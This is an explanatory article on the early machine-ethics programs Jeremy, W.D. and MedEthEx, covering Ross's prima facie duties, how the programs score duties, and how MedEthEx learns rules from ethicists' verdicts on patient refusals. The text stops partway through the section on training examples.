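# Learning to balance moral duties from ethicists' judgments: the W.D. and MedEthEx programs

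## Conflicting duties and the missing decision rule

W.D. and MedEthEx are two computer programs that resolve moral dilemmas by weighing duties. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and Chris Armen, who taught at Amherst College, built them between 2004 and 2006. Both programs take in a dilemma as a set of numbers for how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty. They then reach a verdict using a rule learned from cases an ethicist had already judged. W.D. is named after the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) and uses the seven duties he listed in 1930. MedEthEx, short for Medical Ethics Expert, uses duties from medical ethics.

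In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) gave three reasons for the work. Machines were becoming more autonomous, and the team wanted to find out whether an ethical component could keep them from doing harm. The team also expected ethical theory to benefit from being made exact enough for a computer. Finally, they wanted to solve a specific problem in ethical theory, its lack of a procedure for deciding what to do when duties conflict.

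In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalled that most people at the time regarded ethical machines as science fiction. The project therefore set out to give evidence that a computer can represent ethics and compute with it, and that ethical principles can guide an autonomous system. Workshop and symposium papers came out in 2004 and 2005. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) then presented the medical program as a prototype adviser and a first step toward machines that can deal sensitively with people who need health care.

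### Ross's prima facie duties

Pianalto (2023) explains in *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* that many ethicists are monists, who trace all moral obligations to one ultimate principle. For utilitarians, that principle is to bring about as much happiness as possible. Immanuel Kant's theory also rests on a single principle, and he held that some duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, allow no exceptions. Ross thought both theories oversimplify moral life.

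Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of the book *The Right and the Good*, argued from ordinary cases. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the promise to help the victims of an accident, so promises do have exceptions. But the utilitarian explanation, that helping does more good, also fails in Ross's view. Suppose that keeping a promise would do one person 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would do someone else 1,001. A utilitarian has to recommend breaking it. Ross thought that people who reflect on the case will disagree, and that only a much greater difference could justify breaking the promise. (The figures were for the sake of argument. Ross assumed that good comes in definite amounts but denied that anyone can measure them exactly.)

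Ross instead proposed several basic duties, none of them absolute. He called these prima facie duties, meaning obligations that hold unless a stronger obligation overrides them in the case at hand. He contrasted them with "duty proper", which is what a person ought to do once everything relevant is considered. Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie", Latin for "at first glance", because it suggests an appearance that might turn out to be false. A promise is a real reason to do what was promised, even when other reasons outweigh it, so a person who rightly breaks a promise still owes the other party something, even if only an apology.

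Ross's original list has seven duties:

- **Fidelity**: keeping promises, including the implicit promise to tell the truth that people make when they enter a conversation.
- **Reparation**: making up for the wrongs one has done.
- **Gratitude**: returning the services that others have done one.
- **Justice**: seeing that people enjoy happiness in proportion to their merit.
- **Beneficence**: improving the condition of other people.
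- **Self-improvement**: improving one's own virtue or intelligence.
- **Non-maleficence**: not injuring others.

Ross did not claim that the list was complete or final, and he later shortened it. Anthony Skelton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), counts five basic duties in the mature theory, because Ross came to treat justice and self-improvement as parts of beneficence. Anderson and colleagues kept all seven duties but reworded some of them. Justice, for instance, became treating people as they deserve given their past behaviour and any rights they have, and non-maleficence became causing the least harm.

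### What Ross held about conflicts

Anderson and Anderson describe an everyday conflict in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009). You have promised your elderly parents that you will clean out their overflowing gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend calls to say that her car has broken down some distance away and she needs a ride. She reminds you that you owe her a favour. Cleaning the gutters would fulfil your duty of fidelity, while picking up your friend would fulfil your duty of gratitude. Either would also fulfil your duty of beneficence, because you would be helping someone.

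Ross offered no formula for such a case. The person has to study the situation as fully as possible until reaching "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing. Presumably it would matter whether heavy rain is coming and whether the friend is waiting in a café or on a dark road. Ross wrote that there are no general rules for comparing the stringency of prima facie duties, and that the decision "rests with perception". The phrase comes from Aristotle. David Simpson, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, explains that Aristotle used it for situations where the virtuous course is unclear and people must rely on their own judgment.

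Ross was far more confident about the duties than about such verdicts. He thought it self-evident to any mature person who considers it, much as an axiom of arithmetic is, that having made a promise counts in favour of keeping it. But he thought a verdict on a particular act is never certain. It is not self-evident, because the same act has features that count for it and features that count against it, as well as distant effects that nobody can foresee. It also does not follow logically from the list of duties, because Ross knew of no principle for getting from the separate considerations to the conclusion. He compared reaching a verdict to judging a poem, where a reader sees particular beauties and defects but does not deduce from them how beautiful the whole poem is. Anyone who acts on such a judgment takes what Ross called a moral risk.

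Ross did say something general about conflicts, though critics have often read him as refusing to, as David McNaughton showed in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* (1996). Ross thought that non-maleficence is normally more binding than beneficence, and that keeping a promise normally comes before doing good to others. The weaker duty can still win, but it needs a stronger case. McNaughton also pointed out that some of Ross's examples do not need even this much ranking. Killing one person to keep another alive, for example, does about as much harm as good, so beneficence favours neither course. The killing is wrong because there is a separate duty not to injure, whatever that duty's general weight.

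### Four tests of an ethical theory

The Andersons and Armen agreed with Ross that a good theory needs several duties and that none of them is absolute. They thought the theory unusable as Ross had left it. Anderson and colleagues set four tests for any theory of right action:

- **Consistency**: the theory never implies that one action in one set of circumstances is both right and wrong.
- **Completeness**: it yields an answer in every dilemma a person might face.
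- **Practicality**: people can actually follow it.
- **Agreement with intuition**: its verdicts match the intuitions of expert ethicists.

They argued that without a procedure for resolving conflicts between duties, Ross's theory can fail all four criteria. In the gutters example, fidelity makes going to the parents right and gratitude makes it wrong, which looks inconsistent. The theory is incomplete because it does not single out one correct action, and impractical because a person who wants to follow it does not know what to do. It can also conflict with expert intuition, because people can do whatever they like and then claim that the duty on their side was the weightiest. Anderson and Anderson add that some people have no intuition about a given conflict, that others have opposite intuitions, and that appealing to intuition does not help a machine.

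The charge of inconsistency is the weakest of these. For Ross, going to the parents tends to be right because it keeps a promise and tends to be wrong because it neglects a favour owed. He would contradict himself only by saying that the same act both was and was not the person's duty proper, which he never did. The worry about excuses has more force, though it applies to a careless reading of Ross. Ross used "intuition" to mean a considered judgment, and Pianalto notes that the theory gives most credit to people who are well informed, perceptive, sensitive and rational. Still, when two such people disagree about the friend and the gutters, Ross can offer them no test beyond more reflection.

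The serious complaint is incompleteness, which others had raised before. The political philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1971 that a view with several principles and no reasonable criteria for weighing them is "but half a conception", because without such criteria people have no means of continuing a rational discussion.

Ross would have rejected the demand for a procedure. He argues in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* that a theory's fit with the facts matters more than its simplicity, and he took it to be a fact that an act's rightness depends on its "whole nature" and never follows from one general description of it. He did say that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, but he supplied no weights for calculating that balance and did not believe that anyone could.

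The disagreement is about whether sound judgments about particular conflicts follow a rule that nobody has yet written down. If they do, it may be possible to recover the rule by collecting enough judgments. If Ross was right, a rule that fits the cases collected so far can fail on the next one, because that case may have some feature the rule leaves out. The Andersons worked on the assumption that there is a rule, but not a fixed ranking of duties. Susan Anderson said in the 2021 interview that any duty can sometimes give way to a stronger one, and gave this as the main objection to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which put one duty permanently on top. The team wanted a decision principle, a general rule that says which action is right when duties conflict. Such a rule has to specify the conditions under which one duty prevails and allow another to prevail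 in other cases. Anderson and colleagues also accepted that a computer can learn a decision principle only as far as ethicists agree about the cases.

### The four principles of biomedical ethics

In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four prima facie duties for medical decisions. Three of them, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, also appear on W.D. Ross's list of seven. The fourth, respect for the patient's autonomy, reflects a shift in medicine from doctors deciding for their patients to patients taking a more active part. Like Ross, Beauchamp and Childress had no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. Anderson and colleagues chose their theory for MedEthEx partly because four duties are easier to handle than seven, and partly because ethicists agree more often about medical cases than about cases in other fields. Health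 workers are also likely to know the facts needed to judge how strongly each duty bears on a case, and one member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics.

### Rules from examples

The team planned to have a computer infer the principle behind ethicists' verdicts on dilemmas where they agree. They modelled this approach on Rawls's account of how people work back and forth between moral principles and particular cases. For MedEthEx they used inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces if-then rules from positive and negative examples.

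In an invented example, a computer has to infer a fairground ride's unwritten admission rule from the attendant's decisions about four people. The attendant admits Ann, who is 150 cm tall and alone, and Ben, who is 125 cm tall and with an adult. The attendant turns away Carl, who is 125 cm tall and alone, and Dora, who is 100 cm tall and with an adult. Ann and Ben are positive examples of "may ride", and Carl and Dora are negative examples.

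A clause is a single if-then condition, such as "if a person is at least 140 cm tall, that person may ride". A clause covers an example that meets everything in its "if" part. This one covers Ann but not Ben. Lowering the height to 120 cm would cover Ben, but it would also cover Carl. Keeping the first clause and adding a second solves this: "if a person is at least 120 cm tall and has an adult along, that person may ride". A rule with several clauses covers an example when any one of them does, so this rule covers Ann by the first clause and Ben by the second, but not Carl or Dora.

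In ILP a rule is complete if it covers every positive example in the training set and consistent if it covers none of the negative ones. These requirements are much weaker than the tests of the same names for an ethical theory, which is complete if it answers every possible dilemma. The fairground rule is complete and consistent for these four people, and it still would be with 130 or 145 cm in the first clause.

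MedEthEx learns a relation called "supersedes", which holds between two actions when the first is ethically preferable to the second. A pair of actions in which the ethicist prefers the first is a positive example, and the same pair in reverse order is a negative one. The "if" part of each clause concerns how far the duties favour one action over the other. Anderson and colleagues chose ILP because they did not know beforehand how duties relate to one another. If one duty outweighs a second and the second outweighs a third, for instance, they could not say whether the first must also outweigh the third. They judged that clauses could express such relations, but that adding up fixed weights for the duties could not. Clauses also allow a computer to check that the principle is consistent across all cases.

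## The earlier programs, Jeremy and W.D.

Anderson and colleagues based their first program, Jeremy, on hedonistic act utilitarianism rather than Ross's duties. They regarded this theory as the only one that clearly tries to make ethics computable. It holds that the right action is the available action likely to bring about the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. The program was named after Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher who helped to found utilitarianism and thought of this calculation as "moral arithmetic". The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, dates the program to 2004.

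### Jeremy's arithmetic

A user of Jeremy describes an action and names a person it would affect. The user then chooses one of five descriptions of how the person would feel and one of three likelihoods, which the program converts into numbers:

- **Pleasure**: very pleasurable is 2, somewhat pleasurable is 1, neither is 0, somewhat displeasurable is -1 and very displeasurable is -2.
- **Likelihood**: very likely is 0.8, somewhat likely is 0.5 and not very likely is 0.2.

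The user does this for every person and every action. For each action, Jeremy multiplies each person's pleasure by its likelihood and adds up the products:

net pleasure of an action = sum, over everyone affected, of (pleasure × likelihood)

It then displays the action with the highest total.

The promise to clean the gutters can serve as an example, with invented estimates. For simplicity, suppose the choice affects only one parent and the friend, who is stranded on a dark road.

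| Action | Person | Pleasure | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the gutters | Parent | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clean the gutters | Friend | -2 | 0.5 | -1.0 |
| Pick up the friend | Parent | -1 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Pick up the friend | Friend | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Cleaning the gutters comes to -0.2 and picking up the friend comes to 1.1, so Jeremy's answer is to pick up the friend. If the friend were waiting in a café and the user changed the friend's scores from -2 and 2 to -1 and 1, both actions would come to 0.3. Jeremy would then display both, because the theory treats tied actions as equally right. The promise to the parent and the favour owed to the friend count only to the extent that keeping or neglecting them affects someone's happiness.

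Accounts of Jeremy differ over whether it considered how long a pleasure lasts. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, writes that the program multiplied intensity, duration and probability, all estimated by the user. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) attributes the same three factors to the team's 2004 paper. But Anderson and colleagues mention only amount and likelihood, and they call Jeremy a version of the theory "with simplified input requirements". Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, also describe a program with just those two inputs. With only these inputs, a user who thinks an hour on a dark road is worse than ten minutes has to account for the duration when choosing between "somewhat" and "very" displeasurable.

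Anderson and colleagues concluded that, given the same information, machines can follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as people can, and perhaps better. A machine can calculate exactly where a person would estimate, be impartial, and consider every possible action. They attributed these advantages to an ideal version of such a system. In Jeremy, the user chooses which actions and people to enter and supplies every estimate, so a biased user can still get a biased answer.

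### What the team rejected and what it kept

Anderson and colleagues thought that hedonistic act utilitarianism passes three of their four tests for an ethical theory, because it is consistent and complete and can be made practical. They wrote that most ethicists believe it fails the fourth, agreement with intuition, because it permits violating one person's rights whenever that is likely to produce the best overall result. John Stuart Mill had tried to show in *Utilitarianism* that the utilitarian principle already covers justice, but the team did not think this had persuaded ethicists in general.

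Their example was killing one person to save five. If death scores -2 and is very likely, and survival scores 0, then killing the one totals -1.6 and letting the five die totals -8, so Jeremy would favour the killing. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* raises a similar difficulty, that humiliating one person may give pleasure to everyone else. On Jeremy's scale, three spectators are enough to outweigh the humiliation, because the victim can lower the total by at most 1.6, while three people who are very likely to be mildly amused raise it by 2.4. This result is partly due to the scale, since Bentham's theory does not limit how bad an experience can be.

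Goodall, who writes about automated vehicles, found a comparable unfairness in programming a car to minimise the cost of damage. The car would steer into a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted rider is less likely to suffer an expensive brain injury.

A utilitarian could reply that we should reject the intuition in such cases. The team had already ruled out this reply by making the intuitions of expert ethicists one of the tests. Anyone who rejects that test has less reason to give up Jeremy and less reason to trust the later programs, which learn from ethicists' judgments.

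The team still considered three factors from utilitarianism when judging how strongly a duty bears on an action: how intense the effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects. They combined these into a single duty level, a whole number from -2 for a serious violation of the duty to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Jeremy used the same range for pleasure, but it scores each person separately and adds the scores up, so ten people automatically count for more than one. Because a duty level covers everyone at once, whoever assigns it has to decide whether a mild harm to ten people is a -1 or a -2. Anderson and colleagues wrote that they had "initially" combined the factors this way, which leaves room for separating them again.

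### W.D. and the weighing of duties

Anderson and colleagues thought that Ross's list preserves the best of several theories that each rest on a single principle. They described fidelity, reparation, gratitude and justice as Kantian in spirit. They traced self-improvement to ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, because it recognises a special duty to oneself. Beneficence and non-maleficence both come from utilitarianism, but Ross had separated the good an action may do from the harm it may cause. This separation lets a theory of duties treat the duty not to harm as the stronger, and so reject killing one person to save five. Jeremy, by contrast, puts the harm and the good into the same sum.

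W.D. was the team's program for Ross's theory. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, 2020) dates it to 2004 and gives the clearest later description. The user describes the situation by entering values for how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty. W.D. then uses linear weighting, multiplying each value by a fixed weight for that duty and adding the results, and selects the action with the highest total.

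The gutters example again shows how this works. The levels are invented, and the duties not listed are at 0.

| Action | Fidelity | Gratitude | Beneficence | Sum with all weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the gutters | 2 | -1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pick up the friend | -2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With equal weights, cleaning the gutters wins by 2 to 1 because this table, unlike Jeremy's, includes the promise. If beneficence had a weight of 3 and the other duties stayed at 1, the friend would win by 5 to 4. No duty is absolute in this scheme, because even a duty with a low weight can prevail when enough is at stake. This is consistent with Ross's view, though he did not believe that anyone could supply the weights.

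Rautenbach and Keet describe the team's follow-up to Jeremy slightly differently, as calculating whether an action's net "duty-fulfilling utility" is positive. Both sums in the table are positive, so a program that checked only the sign would approve both actions and leave the dilemma unresolved. Choosing the action with the highest sum resolves it and is closer to Ross's idea that the right act is the one with the best balance.

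The weights have to come from somewhere. Goodall reports that the team trained both W.D. and MedEthEx on test cases with whole-number scores for the duties, and used expert judgment to calibrate the programs' assessments. Suppose an ethicist looks at the case in the table and says that you should pick up your friend. Compared with cleaning the gutters, that action is 4 levels worse on fidelity, 2 levels better on gratitude and 1 level better on beneficence. Weights that agree with the ethicist must therefore satisfy this condition:

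(2 × weight of gratitude) + weight of beneficence > 4 × weight of fidelity

Many sets of weights do. Each further verdict adds another condition and rules some of them out.

It is less clear whether W.D. ever learned if-then rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, state that the team implemented W.D. by ILP, which would make it a direct forerunner of MedEthEx. However, in its 2006 paper on MedEthEx, the team says that the idea of learning rules from cases by ILP was "first postulated" in a 2005 symposium paper, the year after W.D. The word "postulated" suggests a proposal rather than a working program. Dyoub and colleagues also attribute the weighted sum to MedEthEx, whose learned rule has no weights, so they may have confused the two programs' methods. Most likely, W.D. added up weighted duties in 2004, the team proposed rule learning in 2005,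 and MedEthEx then put the proposal into practice. By then the team had decided that fixed weights could not capture how duties relate to one another.

None of these later accounts gives W.D.'s weights, the method for adjusting them, the number of training cases or any dilemma the program resolved. Anderson and colleagues' 2006 article discusses Jeremy and then MedEthEx without mentioning W.D., and the project website has no entry for it. W.D. therefore mainly shows how the team moved from scoring pleasures to scoring duties, and it is poor evidence that a program can handle all seven of Ross's duties.

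### From seven duties to medicine

If each of the seven duties can take five levels, there are 78,125 possible combinations (5 to the power of 7) for a single action, compared with 625 for the four duties of biomedical ethics. A method that depends on ethicists judging cases one at a time is much more likely to work with the smaller number.

Besides the shorter list, medicine offered better data, from health workers who know the facts and ethicists who agree more often. Anderson and colleagues also saw a pressing need for advice. Biomedical research was raising new dilemmas, and an aging baby-boom generation meant more decisions about end-of-life care.

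These are sensible reasons for a first experiment, but they make it an easy test. A program that learns from agreement will do best where agreement is most common, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work in fields where ethicists are divided.

The move also changed the team's goal. Ross meant his duties to apply to all of moral life, and the team's test of completeness was just as broad. Anderson and colleagues now thought it reasonable to believe that legal, business, journalistic and other fields of ethics each have their own set of duties and would each need their own decision principle. A collection of such principles would not settle what to do when a dilemma falls under two fields or none.

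### Why an adviser came first

The team's long-term goal was a machine that follows ethical principles itself, but they chose to start with one that advises people, for four practical reasons. An adviser can serve a select group of people in a limited number of situations, which makes the job smaller. The public will also probably accept an adviser more easily, because people still make the decision and can ignore the advice. Anderson and colleagues expected more controversy over the next step, machines that are moral agents themselves.

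Another reason for building an adviser was that its user can supply information a machine acting alone would have to find out for itself, such as how much harm a treatment might prevent or whether a patient is being pressured. Jeremy and W.D. already worked this way. The drawback is that the advice can be no better than the user's estimates.

The remaining reason was that even experts do not agree on the right answer to every dilemma. An advisory program can allow for this by leaving the hard decisions to its user. Linear weighting is badly suited to that, because it ranks any two actions unless their totals are equal. In the gutters example it would rank one action above the other by a single point, with no sign that thoughtful people might disagree. With the "supersedes" relation in MedEthEx, if the learned rule does not show that either action is preferable to the other, the program makes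 no recommendation and leaves the decision to the user.

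## How a patient's refusal is turned into numbers

MedEthEx advises on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The health worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. Anderson and colleagues explain that health workers should not challenge a patient's autonomy unnecessarily, but they may have concerns about why the patient is refusing.

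Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, lists ten norms that reflect the prevailing consensus in secular bioethics. Under the first, patients who are capable of making decisions may refuse any treatment for any reason, as long as the refusal does not put others at risk. MedEthEx leaves this right intact. Treating the patient by force is not an option, and the health worker only has to decide whether to raise the subject again.

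"Competent" sets a lower bar than "fully autonomous". Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, report general agreement that patients have the capacity to decide if they can understand what they are told, see what it means for their health, reason about the options and communicate a choice. In practice, doctors usually treat capacity as a yes-or-no matter. For a patient's decision to be fully autonomous, Anderson and colleagues require three further things:

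- The patient sufficiently understands the medical situation and what is likely to happen without treatment.
- The decision is sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money.
- It is also sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that will probably change.

A woman who turns down an operation because she cannot pay for it may be perfectly competent, but her decision is not fully autonomous.

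The dilemma involves three of the four duties of biomedical ethics: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. The team left out the fourth, justice, which concerns the fair distribution of health care, and planned to add it later to see how far bioethicists agree about it. Meier and colleagues started from the same four principles when they built METHAD, a clinical ethics adviser. They also left out justice, because they saw no consensus on which theory of it should guide distribution.

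### What each duty level means

Anderson and Anderson explain that it is necessary to record how strongly an action satisfies or violates a duty, not only whether it does. Allowing great harm to a patient is ethically different from allowing some harm, and supporting a fully autonomous decision is different from supporting a doubtful one. For this dilemma, the team defined the duty levels as follows.

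| Level | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will probably prevent severe harm to the patient | This action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The health worker does as the patient wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
| +1 | This action will probably prevent some harm | This action will probably improve it somewhat | The health worker does as the patient wishes but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
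| 0 | This action will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Does not occur |
| -1 | This action will probably cause some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | The health worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
| -2 | This action will probably cause severe preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved it significantly | Does not occur |

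Autonomy has only three levels. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, while trying again to change the patient's mind scores -1 either way. A level of 0 would mean that the duty is not involved, but a refusal always involves the patient's autonomy. A level of -2 would mean forcing the treatment on the patient, which neither action does. Because trying again always scores -1, pressing a patient who has thought the matter through counts as no worse a violation than pressing one who is misinformed.

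The negative levels for beneficence depend on what the other action could have achieved, because accepting a refusal does not itself make the patient's life worse. Suppose a patient refuses a hearing aid that would make conversation much easier. Accepting the refusal scores -2 because trying again to change the patient's mind could have led to a significant improvement. If no hearing aid could help, accepting would leave the patient's life the same but score 0.

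Non-maleficence works similarly, since the harm is what the untreated illness will do. This is a broad reading of the duty. Meier and colleagues describe non-maleficence as a demand that medical staff not inflict harm, so METHAD uses it for the risks and side effects of treatment. METHAD counts the treatment's possible benefits, including any gain in life expectancy, under beneficence. An antibiotic that prevents complications would count mainly towards beneficence in METHAD, whereas in MedEthEx it also counts towards non-maleficence. The difference matters because Ross gave priority to a duty not to injure people, rather than a duty to protect them from illness.

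### The 18 possible cases

Five levels for each of three duties could give 125 combinations for one action and 15,625 for a pair of actions. The refusal dilemma allows far fewer, because most of the levels depend on one another. If the illness is likely to do some harm without treatment, accepting the refusal scores -1 for non-maleficence and trying again scores +1. If it is likely to do severe harm, the scores are -2 and +2. The two actions also have opposite scores for beneficence.

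Three facts therefore determine all six levels. Let *a* be 2 if the decision is fully autonomous and 1 if it is not. Let *h* be 0, 1 or 2 if treatment could prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, and let *b* be 0, 1 or 2 if it could bring no benefit, some benefit or significant benefit.

| Action | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | -1 | +*h* | +*b* |
| Accept | +*a* | -*h* | -*b* |
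| Duty difference (accept minus try again) | *a* + 1 | -2*h* | -2*b* |

Since *a* can take two values and *h* and *b* can take three each, there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases. Wallach (2007) gave the number as 16 in a talk on machine ethics, but his description of the program's world as "a very confined ethical universe" still applies with 18.

The last row of the table gives the duty differences, which are the first action's levels minus the second's. A duty favours the first action if its difference is positive and the second if it is negative. Reversing the order of the actions reverses every sign. When accepting the refusal is the first action, the difference for autonomy is always 2 or 3, and the differences for the other two duties are 0, -2 or -4. Autonomy therefore always favours accepting, while each of the other duties favours either trying again or neither action.

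Subtraction usually loses information. Levels of +2 and 0 give the same difference as +1 and -1, for example. In this dilemma nothing is lost, because each difference that can occur comes from only one pair of levels. However, the three facts do not affect the differences equally. Going from some harm to severe harm changes the non-maleficence difference by two, because the levels of both actions move. Going from a doubtful decision to a fully autonomous one changes the autonomy difference by only one, because trying again stays at -1. (Whether such distances mean anything is a separate question.)

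Anderson and colleagues plot the cases as points in a three-dimensional space, with one axis for each duty. A difference between two levels can be any whole number from -4 to 4, so the space has 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 points. The 18 cases occupy 18 points when the levels for trying again are subtracted from those for accepting, and another 18 when the subtraction is reversed. The remaining 693 points match no refusal the program can represent. For instance, a difference of 1 in non-maleficence never arises.

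### From questions to levels

During training, an ethicist enters a case's levels directly by choosing a description for each action and duty, from "very satisfied" to "very violated", and then states which action is right. A health worker who wants advice instead answers questions about the patient, and the program's interface converts the answers into levels. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, describe the trainer as assigning intensities to four duties, including justice, but the refusal dilemma uses only three.

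The interface contains a finite-state machine for each duty. A finite-state machine is a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, much like a flowchart. The starting and intermediate states are questions, and each answer determines the next state. The final states are duty levels or requests for more information. The team based this part of the program on what ethicists know about the dilemma.

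The conditions for a fully autonomous decision suggest how the machine for autonomy could work:

1. Does the patient understand the illness and what is likely to happen without treatment? If not, accepting scores +1. If so, go to question 2.
2. Is the patient under pressure from other people or from circumstances such as a lack of money? If so, accepting scores +1. If not, go to question 3.
3. Is the decision due to pain, medication, an irrational fear, or a value that will probably change? If so, accepting scores +1. If not, it scores +2.

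A user who does not know an answer would be prompted for more information, which may mean talking to the patient again. The machines for the other duties could be simpler. For non-maleficence, the user would only need to say whether the refusal is likely to lead to harm that the treatment could prevent and, if so, whether the harm would be severe. Two similar questions would be enough for beneficence.

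In an example from Anderson and Anderson, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid him to take medication. The antibiotic would probably prevent complications from his illness, but these are unlikely to be severe. He understands the consequences of refusing it.

Because he understands the consequences, the user passes the first question about autonomy. Nothing in the description suggests outside pressure, so the user also passes the second. For the third, it matters that his beliefs are long-standing, because values that are likely to change would count as an internal constraint. The decision is fully autonomous, and accepting it scores +2. Accepting it will also lead to some harm that the antibiotic could have prevented, which is a -1 for non-maleficence, and the patient will miss out on some benefit, which is a -1 for beneficence. The complete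 scores are as follows:

| Action | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| Accept | +2 | -1 | -1 |
| Duty difference (accept minus try again) | 3 | -2 | -2 |

The program uses only these numbers to reach its verdict, which here should be to accept the refusal. If the infection were likely to kill the patient, the levels for both harm and benefit would rise to 2 for one option and fall to -2 for the other, and the differences would be 3, -4 and -4.

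The scores depend on the user's judgment. If a doctor thought the patient was afraid of what his congregation would say, accepting the refusal would score only +1 for autonomy. The beneficence score is also debatable. The example mentions only one effect of the antibiotic, preventing complications, and that already counts under non-maleficence. A user who saw no further benefit would enter 0 for beneficence and get a different one of the 18 cases.

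The ethicist who trains the program and the health worker who consults it also need to judge severity alike. If the ethicist would rate two weeks of fever as "some harm" but a nurse rates it as severe, the program will apply what it learned about severe harm to a milder case.

### What the numbers leave out

Unlike Jeremy, MedEthEx has no separate scale for likelihood, because the word "likely" is already part of the definitions of harm and benefit. A treatment that works six times out of ten can therefore get the same level as one that almost never fails. Doctors normally care about the difference. The clinical case checklist in the University of Washington's *Bioethics Tools*, adapted from a textbook by Albert Jonsen, Mark Siegler and William Winslade, covers each treatment option's probability of success. METHAD's users enter both the size and the likelihood of each expected effect.

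The levels also don't reflect how likely the patient is to change his mind. In the antibiotic example, trying again scores +1 for non-maleficence because taking the drug would prevent some harm. But another conversation prevents harm only if it persuades him. A man with long-standing religious objections will probably refuse again, while someone who merely misread the leaflet might quickly agree. Trying again gets the same +1 in both cases, as though either patient were certain to take the drug.

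There is also no separate scale for duration. The assessor could rate both a month of bad pain and a slight limp for life as "some harm", or call one of them severe. The University of Washington checklist separates acute problems from chronic ones and includes whether a problem is reversible. METHAD treats life expectancy and quality of life as separate quantities, because a treatment can improve one at the expense of the other. Dialysis, for example, prolongs life but lowers its quality. Users can record which the patient cares about more.

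Dialysis also shows that a treatment can itself do harm. In all 18 cases, trying again scores 0 or higher for both non-maleficence and beneficence, so side effects cannot count against trying again. A user could subtract them from the benefit beforehand, but the program would then have no record of them. This is a serious gap, since a patient may well refuse a treatment because of its side effects. METHAD records the size and likelihood of a treatment's adverse effects and how willing the patient is to risk them.

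The numbers also leave out most of the patient's reasons. A religious objection and a considered preference for a shorter life without hospitals both give +2 if the decision is fully autonomous. A false rumour, a bullying relative, severe pain and a lack of money all give +1. The advice in all four of these cases is to "try again", although a health worker would correct the rumour, speak to the patient alone, treat the pain or look for money.

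Meier and colleagues point out that too many questions would overburden users, while too few would produce advice too general for real cases. They settled on 20 inputs and trained METHAD on 69 cases of several types. The program then performed poorly on the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. When competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, METHAD's support for treating them anyway was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of its training cases had paired large benefits and few side effects with a decision to treat, and the program had not learned that autonomy can override those benefits. The team reduced the problem by adding more cases in which autonomy is decisive. MedEthEx considers only three facts, so it is less likely to underweight autonomy in this way.

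The omission of other people is the hardest to defend. A duty level is supposed to cover everyone affected, but the definitions of harm and benefit for this dilemma mention only the patient. Suppose a second man refuses the same antibiotic for the same religious reasons and faces the same mild complications, but his infection is contagious. His levels would be identical to the first man's. Yet the norm that Shea describes protects only the first refusal, because the second puts others at risk.

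Anderson and Anderson accept that such pairs would reveal a fault in the scoring. They write that if two dilemmas appear to have the same levels but ethicists recommend different actions, then either an ethically relevant feature is missing or the range of levels is too narrow. Ethicists who would accept the first man's refusal might well want the doctor to try again with the second, and no rule that uses only these levels could agree with them about both men.

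## How the rule is learned from cases

The duty levels describe a dilemma but do not determine how to resolve it. MedEthEx learns that from an ethicist's verdicts on other cases. The verdicts came from the project's own ethicist and from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's 1989 book on surrogate decisions, *Deciding for Others*. Anderson and colleagues describe the learning procedure in their 2006 conference paper on the program.

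### Two examples from every verdict

The program writes "A1 is ethically preferable to A2" as supersedes(A1, A2). "Supersedes" is a predicate, meaning it becomes a true or false statement when its blanks are filled, in this case with any two actions.

If an ethicist judges that a health worker should accept a patient's refusal, the program stores supersedes(Accept, Try again) as a positive example. It then swaps the two actions to make the negative example, supersedes(Try again, Accept). The swap reverses the sign of each duty difference, so -4, -4 and 3 become 4, 4 and -3.

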